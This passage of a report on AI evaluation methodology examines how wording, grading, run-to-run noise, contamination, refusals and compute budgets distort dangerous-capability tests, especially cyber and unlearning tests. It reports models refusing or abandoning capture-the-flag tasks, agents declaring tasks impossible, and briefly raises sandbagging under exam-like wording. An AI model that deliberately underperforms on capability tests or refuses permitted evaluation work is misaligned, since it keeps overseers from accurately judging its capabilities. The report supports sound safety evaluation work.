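Models may also refuse to answer dangerous-capability tests, a complication that school science questions lack. Claude Fable 5 refused in 87 of its 90 attempts on the original prompts, while five other models never refused. When Wang and colleagues kept the scientific task but added an opening that described the harm it could cause, those five models refused between 70% and 90% of the time. The opening adds information, so it is more than a rephrasing, but the result shows that the text around a task can determine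 whether a test measures a model's ability at all. One of the two ways that Wang and colleagues calculate scores counts a refusal as 0, which lowers the average of a model that would otherwise score well.

None of these studies measures the effect of rewording on cyberattack tasks. The programming results in Brittlebench come closest, but they concern short exercises and damaged text. An agent attacking a practice network might be less sensitive to wording, because it can notice an error message and correct a misunderstanding, or more sensitive, because an early misreading can send it after the wrong target for the rest of the run.

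Rephrasing can also move a score more when the test is small. The average losses of one or two points come from benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, where gains on some questions largely cancel out losses on others. In a suite of 30 tasks, each task is worth 3.3 points, so a paraphrase that changes the result of two tasks in the same direction moves the score by almost seven points.

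## How much of the change is really due to wording

When a score moves by seven points after a rewording, the new words are only one possible cause. The grader may have marked a correct answer wrong, or the model may have had an unlucky run. The new version may be harder than the old one, or the model may have memorised the old one. The cause matters for a safety case because a grading mistake usually makes a model look less capable than it is, while memorised questions make it look more capable.

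### Rigid grading

Many benchmarks grade answers by fixed rules. A program may search the reply for a letter from A to D and mark anything else wrong. On multiple-choice tests, evaluators sometimes ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, a method called log-likelihood scoring. Both methods can miss a correct answer if rephrasing the question leads the model to express it differently.

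In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, keeping the questions the same and using 12 templates to vary the wording around them. The templates differed in their instructions, in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the answer.

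Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open-weight model, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates on the harder part of the school science benchmark ARC, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model instead compared written replies with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Average accuracy also rose, so the fixed scoring rules had been missing correct answers.

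A better grading program can also remedy this. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the program simplified each expression and recognised equivalent forms of the same answer, and scores were about as steady across templates as with a judge model. Capture-the-flag tasks should also be fairly safe from this problem, since the program only has to find one exact string.

Better grading did not remove all the variation, though. Hua and colleagues had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. On ARC, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Rigid matching can't explain the other 48%, because people graded those replies. Guessing probably explains some of that variation, as these questions are very hard for a model of Gemma-2's size. But tests of dangerous capabilities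 are often hard too, so evaluators should expect some instability even with a good grader.

### Judge models are sensitive too

Rewording a judge model's instructions can change its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the models' answers fixed and varied only the judge's instructions. Six models responded to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the responses under 12 versions of the instructions.

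The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across prompt versions, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Among versions with the same structure and the same description of the judge's role, which differed only in surface wording, the share still varied by up to 20.1 points.

Copyright requests were by far the most sensitive, with a swing of 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. The chemical and biological swing is still large in relative terms, because the average harmful rate for those requests was only 5.5%. Zhang had no human grades to compare with, so we can't tell from the experiment which instructions were the most accurate. HarmBench also measures whether a model gives harmful help, which is closer to a test of safeguards than a test of ability.

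These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, who gave the judge nearly the same instructions throughout each benchmark. A judge with fixed instructions can still be too strict or too lenient by the same amount on every phrasing of a question. The scores would then be consistent across phrasings but could all be on the wrong side of a capability threshold.

Rewording the instructions affects some grading tasks more than others. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop, roughly three times the next largest, came when the judge rated the coherence of a summary from one to five.

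Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* that, after a correction for chance agreement, yes-or-no questions were no steadier than questions with more possible grades. Their yes-or-no questions were subjective, such as whether a reply is interesting. Agreement was higher when judges rated whether an answer followed from the evidence (0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) than when they rated the general quality of a response (0.28). Human annotators who worked from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. A concrete criterion seems to matter more than the number of possible grades. For a cyber test, "Does the answer identify the vulnerability on line 40?" is probably a safer question for a judge than "How good is this analysis?"

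### Run-to-run noise

Scores on a small test can vary a lot from run to run. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 tasks. Its scores on two identical runs will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. If an evaluator changed the wording between those runs, the difference would look like prompt sensitivity.

To separate the effect of wording from noise, evaluators can repeat the original prompt and see how much the score varies. In a five-day project in 2026, trainees on an AI safety course did this with 14 models. They used a language model to write 26 variations of their prompts, including changes to formatting and tone. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, then compared the change after rewording with the change between repeats. Without that comparison, they could not have told how much of the change was due to rewording, because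 noise alone produces some difference every time.

On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rewording the prompts changed almost all the models' scores more than repeating them did. The results were less clear on tests of honesty and of attempts to persuade. This evidence is weak because the three tests used only seven original prompts in total. Some rewordings, such as presenting a request as hypothetical, arguably also changed its meaning. The project also measured how models behave rather than what they can do, so its results may not apply to tests of dangerous capabilities.

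Other researchers have found a much clearer difference between rewording an instruction and repeating it. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models rated a robot's progress on a task from images. The average standard deviation of the ratings was 0.09 across ten calls with the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases of it.

With fewer repeats, it is harder to tell how much of a change is noise. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to describe alien creatures. Three judge models counted how many of ten features differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The researchers then tried five rewordings of the basic prompt. Between two wordings, a model's average score typically differed by 1.21 points out of 10. The judges agreed closely, so grading differences are an unlikely cause.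 But each model answered each rewording only ten times, and a rough calculation from the spread of scores under the original prompt suggests that chance alone would produce differences of about 0.6 points. Noise therefore explains some of the change, but probably not all.

A noisy baseline can also hide a real effect. Subasic and colleagues measured how often judges agreed with themselves when the prompt stayed the same. Agreement was 0.89 with randomness turned almost off, but only 0.39 at a common setting that allows more randomness. Rewording the prompt with randomness almost off brought average agreement down to about that same low level. In the noisier setting, an evaluator could easily conclude that wording had no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this mistake by not interpreting results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They also found that one judge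 seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside agent software, but only because it had become less consistent with itself.

Making the model's outputs less random makes wording effects easier to see, though it may not match how people use the model. Evaluators can also reduce noise by giving the model the same items under both phrasings and comparing the results item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this because it can remove much of the variation from the choice of questions. An unusually hard item then affects both scores equally.

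A model that answers a prompt consistently can still be sensitive to its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the most important genes from a set of experimental data. Repeating a prompt produced very similar lists, but two similarly worded prompts produced different ones. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in the instructions.

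### Changed meaning or difficulty

Even careful researchers sometimes change a task by accident when they reword it. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers. A consistent judge had to answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other. The benchmark counted this as disagreement, which made every judge look less stable than it was.

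Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases and then filter out the bad ones. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, for example, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first removed paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. A judge model then checked whether both versions asked for the same information, and a separate model checked whether each version logically implied the other, which catches added or missing conditions. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

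Even an error rate of a few percent among paraphrases can be as large as the effect under study. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of school mathematics problems with a stricter filter that required two judge models to approve each paraphrase. They measured how often a model's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across versions. Under the stricter filter, this rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but stayed at almost 13% for GPT-3.5, an older model. The researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter. This holds for the general pattern, but bad paraphrases may have caused a third to a half of the apparent instability in the two stronger models.

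Judge models can also approve paraphrases that a person would reject. In *SPARTA* (2025), which concerns instructions for finding objects in images, judge models often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. *SPARTA* addressed this by giving the judge better instructions, keeping only paraphrases with the top score, and using a separate program to remove those whose meaning was too far from the original. Such programs can catch obvious failures, but a high similarity score does not guarantee a stable result. Subasic and colleagues found almost no relationship between the similarity of two prompts and how well the judges' verdicts agreed.

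A paraphrase can keep the correct answer and still change how hard the question is. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) show this with hacking tasks in *Capture the Flags*. They rewrote the code in 16 challenges without changing the weakness the solver had to exploit, then ran the reference solution on each new version to confirm that it still worked. This is a stronger check than asking a judge model, because it shows directly that the task has the same solution.

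Renaming variables and functions in the code made little difference to the models' success rate, and the rate was about 95% after the researchers inserted conditions that had no effect on the program. It fell to 64% when they combined several kinds of unnecessary code, and to 28% when they used a program that scrambles and compresses code. The exploit was the same each time, but it was harder to find. The researchers changed the code rather than the wording of the instructions, but a long or confusing paraphrase could make a task harder in the same way.

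When a rewording moves every model's score in the same direction, it may have changed the task itself. One rewording in AlienBench replaced "a creature that lives on an alien planet" with "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", and all ten models scored higher than with the original prompt. "Organism" includes plants and microbes, so the new version may have led to stranger answers. If only one model's score had changed, a quirk of that model would have been a more likely explanation.

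Evaluators may suspect that a particular change in meaning affects scores, for example that wording which sounds like an exam triggers sandbagging. To test this, they need to compare the exam wording with neutral rewordings as well as with repeats of the original. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes to a patient's gender or style of writing affected two models' medical advice. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than run-to-run noise, but 12 of those 14 were statistically indistinguishable from the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

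The neutral rewording should also change about as many words as the wording under test. Yang and colleagues found that answers to one question changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and in 14% when it altered 60%. They warn that their neutral paraphrases may have shifted the emphasis of a medical case, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

### Memorised questions

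A lower score after rewording may mean that the first score was too high because the model had seen the questions during training, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorised a question may answer it correctly without being able to solve a similar one.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, contamination can cause a false alarm. Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 50% and a model can really solve 40% of such tasks. If it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 52%, and the developer would then add safeguards the model does not need. Taking the highest score across several phrasings normally protects well against missing a capability, but here it would keep the inflated score.

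Contamination is a current problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro could state four requirements that appeared only in a music task's hidden test. Some base models, which have had only their initial training, reproduced whole benchmark questions with their reference answers. Such output is better evidence of contamination than a drop in score, because a model could hardly produce it without having seen the material.

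In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) checked whether paraphrasing can reveal memorised questions. They used results from small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and found that memorisation does raise scores on the original questions relative to paraphrases, as expected. This advantage grew by an average of 18.7 points after the training, but shrank by 1.2 points for models trained only on legitimate practice questions.

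But the same gap can appear without memorisation. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, even the clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the rewording made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the gap of a clean version of the same model. This is difficult with a frontier model because there may be no version that evaluators know to be clean.

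Paraphrasing also fails if the model has memorised the paraphrase. Models trained on the reworded questions showed no sign of contamination in this comparison. Xiao and Cheng detected it with newly written questions of the same kind, on which the models did far worse than on the paraphrases. New questions are also useful in cyber tests because a model that has read a published solution may remember the method, which will still work after someone rewords the task or renames the variables.

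A fall in accuracy after rewording can often be explained without contamination, though several studies interpret it as a sign of contamination. In *SPENCE* (2026), models turned questions into database queries, and their accuracy fell as the grammar of the paraphrases differed more from the original. The paper treats this as a possible sign of memorisation. But Yang and colleagues found that answers change more often as a paraphrase alters more words, which could produce a similar pattern without contamination.

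*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that scores on the academic benchmark MMLU fell by an average of 7.0 points when questions referred to their subject indirectly. The drop was largest in law and ethics, at 19.8 points. These subjects also had high rates of contamination, which may explain part of the drop. But the test used only 100 questions across six subjects, and indirect questions may simply be harder.

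Memorisation should mostly cause a model to get the original question right and the paraphrase wrong. Faghih and colleagues also found many changes in the other direction, where a model failed the original but answered a paraphrase correctly. Memorising the original cannot explain those cases, which are also the ones that matter most to an inability argument.

### How to tell the explanations apart

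An evaluator can check for these causes in the following order, which starts with the cheapest test.

1. **Grade the same replies again.** Save the replies to both phrasings and grade them with a different method, or with reworded instructions to the judge. People should check the replies on which the graders disagree. If the difference between the phrasings disappears, rigid or inconsistent grading caused it. Log-likelihood scoring leaves no replies to check, so the evaluator has to collect written ones first.
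2. **Repeat both prompts.** Run each phrasing several times on the same items, with the same settings. If the scores differ no more between phrasings than between repeats, there is no evidence of a wording effect. If the repeats vary widely, the evaluator needs more runs before drawing a conclusion.
3. **Check the paraphrases.** Ask people who have not seen the results whether both versions require the same answer and are equally difficult. They should review items whose results stayed the same as well as those that changed. Where a task has a reference solution, run it on both versions. Then try both phrasings on other models, because a similar change in all of them suggests that the task itself became easier or harder.
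4. **Write new items.** Create unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and present them in the original style. If the model does well on the old items but badly on both their paraphrases and the new items, it has probably memorised the old ones. If it does equally well on the old and new items but badly on the paraphrases, the ability is probably real and the paraphrases are failing to bring it out.

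## How a poorly worded test misses a capability

The phrasing that matters most depends on the purpose of the test. A company that sells a chatbot wants good answers for every customer, including those who write awkward requests, so the phrasing that gives the worst result matters most. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities needs to know the best result a motivated attacker could get.

### Worst and best phrasings

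In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue that products should be tested on the phrasings they handle worst, because it is unrealistic to expect users to master prompt design. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a set of everyday tasks, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. They used GPT-4 Turbo to estimate how likely each model's answer was to be better than GPT-4 Turbo's own.

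Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from 2023, scored 32.2% on the original requests. Counting only the worst phrasing of each request, it scored 9.4%, and counting only the best, 54.9%. The average over all eleven wordings was 29.2%. Suppose a company required at least 25% from its product, and a regulator set a danger threshold of 50% on the same scale. The model's average would pass both tests, but the model would fail the company's test on the worst phrasings, which matter for reliability, and the regulator's test on the best phrasings, which matter for danger.

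The gap between best and worst is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the highest and lowest of eleven scores also reflect run-to-run noise and inconsistent judging. The same phrasing was the worst for all three Llama models in only 2% of requests, which may matter more than the gap for current models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked well for the last model will work well for the next.

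For a danger test, the "best" phrasing is the best one the attacker in the risk model could find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tries to match its prompts to that attacker. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that a test about inexperienced attackers should use prompts that reflect their limited experience, perhaps taken from recordings of such people using AI. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A prompt written by a security expert may contain knowledge that a novice lacks, so the result would overstate what the novice could do. However, a novice can also copy a good prompt from someone else.

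Under the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, evaluators should at least match the attacker's effort. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further and argue that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state.

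### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

The best-known case of a missed capability comes from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), whose security tests included exploiting buffer overflows, flaws that let a program's input spill past the memory reserved for it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had a long way to go and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence at that time.

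Two members of Google's Project Zero security team, Glazunov and Brand (2024), thought the test was unrealistically difficult. Its prompt contained the program's full source code and required a reply in a fixed data format that allowed only the answer, so the model could not reason in writing. Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason and work in up to 16 steps. It also provided a code browser, a Python tool and a debugger, and checked solutions automatically.

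The table shows the scores on the buffer-overflow tasks. Where a model had 20 attempts, its best result on each task counts.

| Setup | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Naptime with one added sentence, 20 attempts | not reported | up to 0.72 |

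Barnett and Thiergart write that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities in the original test, but its score of 0.05 is an average in which a partial solution earns 0.5. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the test with the original prompt, every success was partial. The model may not have fully solved any task in the original test either.

Extra attempts explain little of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement, since 20 attempts with the original prompt raised its score only to 0.20. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt, but Naptime added tools, extra steps and room to reason all at once. Glazunov and Brand did not test these separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the prompt.

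The added sentence gives much clearer evidence about wording. Neither the original prompt nor Naptime's first prompt mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. Glazunov and Brand noticed in the transcripts that this omission held back the smaller models, so they added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get a score of 1.0. With the same tools and number of attempts, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The sentence is a hint, so it goes slightly beyond rephrasing, but it only states a goal that any attacker would already have. Glazunov and Brand did not report trying it in the original setup, where a model with no room to reason might have gained nothing from it.

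On another set of tasks, in which the model had to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand kept the original prompt but detected crashes more reliably. A single Naptime attempt raised it only to 0.36. With 20 attempts, Naptime reached 0.76, against 0.42 for the original prompt. But some of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. Naptime's score fell to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed it, so part of the higher score had come from a flaw in the test.

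### Misread instructions

The score in a case like this doesn't show why the model failed. To find out, an evaluator has to read the transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's comments, its tool calls and their results.

Suppose an evaluator tells an agent to "report the flaw" in a practice system. The agent finds the flaw and writes a clear report, but the grading program accepts only a flag, so the run counts as a failure. The transcript of such a run contains competent work towards the wrong goal. The failure categories in *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks, include misreading the input data, using a different method from the one requested, and analysing fewer samples than the prompt specified.

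An evaluator can find where a model misread an instruction by checking where its run diverges from a reference solution. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest starting with models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. If the instruction was unclear, the evaluator can rewrite it and run the task again. If it was already clear, the misreading may be a real weakness, though a user watching the run could still correct it.

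### Answer formats that get in the way

A required format can make a model fail by leaving it no room to work through the problem, as in CyberSecEval 2. In the transcript, the model gives its answer with no reasoning or calculation before it. An easy way to check whether the format caused the failure is to let the model work first and put only its final answer in the required format.

In other cases the model does the work but can't deliver the result. It may write the correct flag in a comment and never submit it, or format a command so that the agent software can't read it. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, it had trouble with tool calls and output formatting, and they took steps to address these problems. Evaluators can detect such failures by searching the whole transcript for the right answer and counting the tool calls that produced formatting errors.

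### Refusals counted as failures

A model that refuses a task often scores zero, just like one that can't do it, but a refusal doesn't support an inability argument.

UK AISI found a severe example in its own tests when it examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. In about 30% of one model's attempts, nearly every message was an apology and a refusal. The model usually typed these into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The researchers noticed because these transcripts were all unusually long, at around 800 messages. They concluded that they could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

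Other refusals are harder to spot. Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and got an unexpectedly low score. They read some of the transcripts and found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few cases, because the models refused in many different ways. Dubois and colleagues then had a judge model sort whole transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, avoiding the task without saying so, and persistent refusal. They advise evaluators to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, including transcripts in which it found no refusal.

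Leaving refusals out of the score does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 35 of the other 70. It scores 35% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the evaluator drops them. But the 50% may also be inaccurate, because the model may refuse the most harmful tasks, and those may be easier or harder than the rest. If it could have solved all 30, its true score would be 65%. A developer with a threshold of 60% could not use this result to rule out the capability.

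As in DRYLAB-Bench, wording can affect whether a model refuses. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 400 multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, which the models almost never refused. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 complied with 10% to 15% of these and GPT-4o with 50%, although both had answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If an evaluator had used the open-ended version and counted refusals as failures, o1 would have seemed to know far less than GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the 39 requests are a small and unusually sensitive subset, and answer options make a question easier.

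The usual remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. Evaluators still need to check its transcripts for refusals. Bowen and colleagues point out that some models in a later Meta study kept refusing, even though Meta described those tests as "without guardrails".

### Missing hints about tools or strategy

A prompt may state the goal clearly but leave out something the model needs to know to reach it, such as that a debugger is available or that the model is allowed to write and run its own programs. The transcript then shows the model doing long calculations without running code, or guessing at answers it could have checked. Glazunov and Brand give the example of converting numbers to 32-bit binary, which is trivial with Python but easy to get wrong without it.

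Counting the calls to each tool is a quick way to notice this. In UK AISI's study, one model made 80% of its tool calls to the flag-submission tool, while most of the others mainly used the command line. That pattern suggests the model was guessing, either because it didn't understand what the other tools were for or because it had no better approach, though the counts can't show which. Rerunning the test with a sentence about the tools would help distinguish these explanations.

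A hint must not go beyond what the attacker would know. Telling the model that it may use a debugger is fair if the attacker could provide one. Telling it which line of code to examine gives away part of the solution, which is fair only if the risk model assumes the attacker already knows that line.

### Agents that stop early

Agents sometimes give up on a task they might have solved. In UK AISI's study, several models made a first attempt and then declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for the user. These messages tended to be long and to appear late in the run, as tool calls became rarer. An evaluator can find such cases by looking for failed runs that made few tool calls near the end or left much of the budget unused.

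The agent software was supposed to prevent this by telling a model to proceed using its best judgement whenever it replied without calling a tool. Three models still called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. UK AISI thought that changing the system prompt and this reminder might help but didn't test this, so the study doesn't show how many of the failures were due to wording. The newest model from each of the two developers rarely gave up in this way.

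In a later experiment, reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models keep working after they had submitted an answer. In one version, the researchers told the models only that their answer had been saved and invited them to improve it or try a different approach. The share of tasks with at least one successful submission rose by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

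Inviting the models to continue doesn't fully explain this, since they also used more computation and had more guesses. Someone who can't recognise the right answer among several may not benefit from the extra guesses. On most benchmarks the score was lower when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission. But attackers can often tell whether a break-in has worked. When the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 9 points to 25.

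Many agents fail without stopping early. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools. In 26.7% of failed runs, the agent gave up early or returned an invalid answer. In 48.6%, the agent kept using its tools after an error but never recovered, so telling it to keep going would probably not have helped.

### Larger budgets in cyber tests

Sometimes the evaluator stops the agent too soon by limiting how many tokens it can use. UK AISI's earlier cyber tests had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models much larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens in UK AISI's case. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose above 10 million.

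Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. UK AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. An increase of that size could take a model across a capability threshold.

Ordinary attackers can afford such budgets. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. The non-expert in the cyber safety case template, who had up to $1,000 to spend, could pay for about a hundred runs at the average cost. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated networks by up to 59% and required no particular technical expertise from the person running the model.

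UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by the time a skilled person would need for the longest cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

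Changes in wording can't explain these gains. The researchers let each run continue to the full limit and then counted how many had succeeded within each smaller token budget, so the prompt was the same at every budget. UK AISI could not precisely separate the agent software's contribution from the model's. It also did not vary the wording, so it is unclear whether the model could have solved the same tasks with fewer tokens if given a better prompt.

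A larger budget helps on some benchmarks but not others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budgets for several benchmarks with much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of advanced mathematics problems, but by less than 2 points on two software benchmarks and hardly at all on medical questions. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget improved results on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of cyber defence. UK AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit.

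An evaluator can separate the effects of wording and computation by testing two prompts at two computation budgets. Suppose the old prompt scores 10% with a small budget and 15% with a large one, while a new prompt scores 20% and 45%. The new wording alone adds 10 points and the larger budget alone adds 5, but together they add 35. The other 20 points appear only when the model has both, so an evaluator who improved only one would miss them.

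## Reassuring results that hold only for the wording tested

A properly run test can give the same low score every time and still not show that a model is safe. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) compares AI safety evaluations to laboratory experiments, whose results can be valid for the conditions tested without supporting a broader claim. Someone who can't recall the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also includes London, Paris and Rome. Both questions test geography, but failing the first doesn't predict failing the second.

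### Narrow error bars from a single template

Suppose a cyber test has 50 tasks and an evaluator runs each one 40 times, always with the same instruction template. The model succeeds in 200 of the 2,000 attempts, or 10%. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 8.7% to 11.3%, well below a capability threshold of 20%. This interval is correct only for repeated runs of the same prompts.

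With *k* templates and *n* attempts under each, the variance of the average score is roughly:

between-phrasing variance / *k* + run-to-run variance / (*kn*)

Running more attempts shrinks only the second term. If scores under different templates typically differ from their average by 6 points, the true standard error for the one-template test is about 6.0 points instead of 0.7. Running four times as many attempts with that template would barely change it. Dividing the original 2,000 attempts among four templates would cut it to about 3.1 points.

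The usual error bar leaves out variation between prompt templates, which cannot be estimated from a single template. Even with that variation included, the result describes the average phrasing, and an attacker can choose the most effective one.

### Unlearning tests

One kind of safety claim is that a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Machine unlearning is meant to do this after training, without the expense of training a new model. Researchers usually check the result with a "forget set" of questions that the model should now fail and a "retain set" that it should still answer. A common forget set is WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity stand in for more dangerous knowledge. A model that guesses will score about 25%.

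In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about these tests after making small, harmless changes to several of them. One method, ECO, used a classifier to detect forget-set questions and disrupt them before they reached the model. The testing software began every question with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by a topic. Retain-set topics often included the word "college" and forget-set topics did not. The classifier in the first version of ECO had learned to rely on this difference. It sorted the questions perfectly, so repeating the test with the same template would not have exposed the problem. When Thaker and colleagues removed the opening phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

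They also tested RMU, a standard unlearning method, by replacing one wrong answer in each of the retain set's ordinary academic questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material the model was supposed to forget. The unlearned model's accuracy fell by about 28%, while the original model generally did slightly better. A low WMDP score after unlearning may therefore partly reflect a reaction to certain words, whether or not the model still has the knowledge.

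The WMDP benchmark's creators warned that testing on it alone could give a false sense of safety, but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that relied on it exclusively.

### Filtered training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary data and on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They found that many of the WMDP biology questions did not require the knowledge they were meant to test. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. Three other models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when they saw only the answer options.

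The table gives the accuracy of the unfiltered model and the more strictly filtered one.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Answerable from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% |

The filtered model's score on the full test makes it appear to have kept a fair amount of dangerous knowledge, largely because a model can answer some of the questions by spotting patterns in the options. O'Brien and colleagues also used a cloze format, in which the options are never shown together and the evaluator compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. In this format, the filtered models scored near chance and the unfiltered model scored 36.3%.

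The format also affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did so in the cloze format. A developer could truthfully report either method as safer by choosing the format.

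There is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. Filtering might have removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology, so O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds of model on almost 99,000 documents of such questions. Each gained only about two points on the harder biology questions. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific text. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a real gap in knowledge does not prove that a model lacks the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

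### Newer results on removed knowledge

More recently, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on a much wider range of wordings in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, using a benchmark that covers 25 types of paraphrase and 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models facts, including details about invented authors, then applied unlearning and measured how much probability the models still assigned to the right answers.

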